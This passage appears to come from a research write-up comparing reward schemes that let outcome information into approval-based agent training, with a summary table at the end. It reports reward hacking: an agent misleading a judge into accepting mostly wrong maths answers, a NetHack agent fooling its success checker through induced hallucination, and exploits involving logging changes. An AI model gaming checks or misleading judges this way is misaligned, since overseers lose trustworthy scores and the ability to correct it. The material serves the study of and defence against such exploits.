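If an agent has learned to mislead a judge, using the judge's predictions can make the estimate worse. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judge came to accept 94% of the answers when only about 20% were correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula for yes-or-no verdicts. By that formula, if the judge accepted every correct answer, 100 checked answers would give an interval of about ±0.086 with the verdicts and ±0.078 without them. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. The gain can be large with an accurate judge, and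 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can have lower variance than one based only on human evaluation.

The basic method requires the checked and unchecked actions to come from the same distribution, so outcomes from last month's agent may give the wrong correction for this month's. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with 4,961 prompts and five versions of a language-model system, using GPT-5's judgments as the trusted labels. A correction fitted to one version worked well for three others. For a version designed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average, and a small new sample revealed the error. Confidence intervals based on the uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

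Subtracting the average error from every score leaves a one-step agent's choice unchanged, so it can't make an unforeseen exploit more attractive to the agent. It can't improve the agent's choices either, but the developer can use it to decide how much to trust the scores and whether to stop training and investigate. Results that are much better than predicted also deserve investigation, because an exploit usually looks like an unexpectedly good result. If the developer lets every such result raise the scores of similar actions, training can again reward unforeseen exploits.

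### Telling overseers only the averages

Developers could also give overseers an occasional summary of how their predictions turned out. For example, an overseer might learn that 60% of the 200 plans they rated at 0.8 succeeded, without learning which ones. This should reduce overconfidence while revealing little about particular strategies.

Suppose 10 of those plans were exploits that always succeeded and the other 190 succeeded 58% of the time. The overall rate is just over 60%, so the exploits raised it by only about two percentage points. An overseer who lowers every estimate in response will also lower the exploits' scores. If the summary lists plans by type, however, the overseer may see that plans involving changes to the logging settings succeeded every time. The overseer would then have a reason to approve such plans without understanding why they worked.

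Summaries are therefore safer when each group is large and contains many kinds of action. But overseers learn less from very broad summaries, because they can't tell which kinds of plan they misjudge. Overseers may also apply a summary unevenly. One who learns that they have been too optimistic might lower their estimates only for unfamiliar plans, which would change the ranking even though the summary gave no reason to. Developers could test these predictions by comparing an overseer's rankings before and after each summary.

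### Adding an outcome reward to a judge's reward

The least restrictive scheme gives the agent both a judge's reward and a reward for the measured result. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried this in NetHack, a difficult dungeon-exploration game. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens," and trained a reward model on its preferences. The comparisons didn't use the game's scores, although the messages came from recordings of agents trained to raise those scores.

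An agent trained only on the judge's reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards did better still. Performance was best when the two rewards had similar weights, and fell towards that of the score-only agent as the weight on the score increased. Training on the judge's reward also led to less unwanted behaviour. The score-only agent killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earned points, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained only on the judge's reward.

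The combination produced an exploit in a harder task, in which the agent had to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, while agents trained without the judge's reward had made no meaningful progress. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive until it met a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

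An agent trained only on the outcome reward didn't find this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards can lead to bad behaviour together even if each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. The outcome reward had the flaw from the start, but an agent that could barely survive had little opportunity to discover it. The agent learned to survive from the judge's reward, and the outcome reward then made the exploit worthwhile. Finding the oracle earned 50 points, multiplied by a weight of 10, while a message one standard deviation better than average earned 0.1 on its first appearance, so one success was worth as much as 5,000 such messages.

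With a slightly reworded prompt for the judge, the agent went down into the dungeon as intended. When Klissarov and colleagues required the agent to reach the oracle without hallucinating, it still solved the task, though less often. Correcting the measure worked once they knew about the exploit, but a developer who had tried only the reworded prompt might never have learned that the measure was faulty.

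These agents optimized rewards over many steps, as did the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments that learned exploits from a judge's reward combined with an outcome reward. In the test-driven development task, the judge's score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Neither experiment shows what happens when a one-step agent receives an outcome reward only when it succeeds. MONA allows that kind of reward, and the NetHack agent would have received it for the final encounter but not for eating the mold. The agent might still have eaten the mold by accident, because the messages the judge preferred most included two that offered the agent a corpse to eat.

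If developers instead add part of the final return to every step's approval, even a one-step agent can learn an exploit. With weight $\lambda$ on the return, and an agent that always completes the exploit after the first move towards the camera, that move scores higher than the intended one when

$$0.89+1.76\lambda>0.91+0.91\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lambda>0.024.$$

A weight of 2.4% is therefore enough to undo the protection in Camera Dropbox. A small outcome reward is safe only when the overseer's preference for the honest action is large by comparison.

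### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Outcome information let in | Benefit | How an unforeseen exploit can gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rewards for $M$ steps | All rewards within $M$ steps | Less reliance on noisy approval | Its payoff arrives within $M$ steps | Direct test in Camera Dropbox |
| One rising curve | The average result at each score | Better balance with immediate rewards | It draws level, or wins with the help of an immediate reward | Tests of evaluation; effect on agents calculated |
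| Separate corrections by group | The average result for each kind of action | Better rankings | Its group's scores rise | Tests of judges; leak inferred |
| Outcomes only lower scores | Any result below the prediction | Less overestimation | Honest actions lose more | Calculation only |
| Selection by measured return | Up to 4 bits for each choice among 16 | A higher measured return | The developer picks an agent that uses it | Calculation only |
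| Average error from a random sample | One average | Reveals a shared error | It can't, if every score moves equally | Proofs and tests of evaluation |
| Summary feedback | Averages over large groups | Less overconfidence | Detailed groups reveal that it succeeds | Reasoning only |
| Outcome reward added to a judge's reward | The full measured result | Much greater capability in NetHack | Its payoff counts towards earlier steps | Exploits in NetHack and two language-model tasks, all with agents optimized over several steps |
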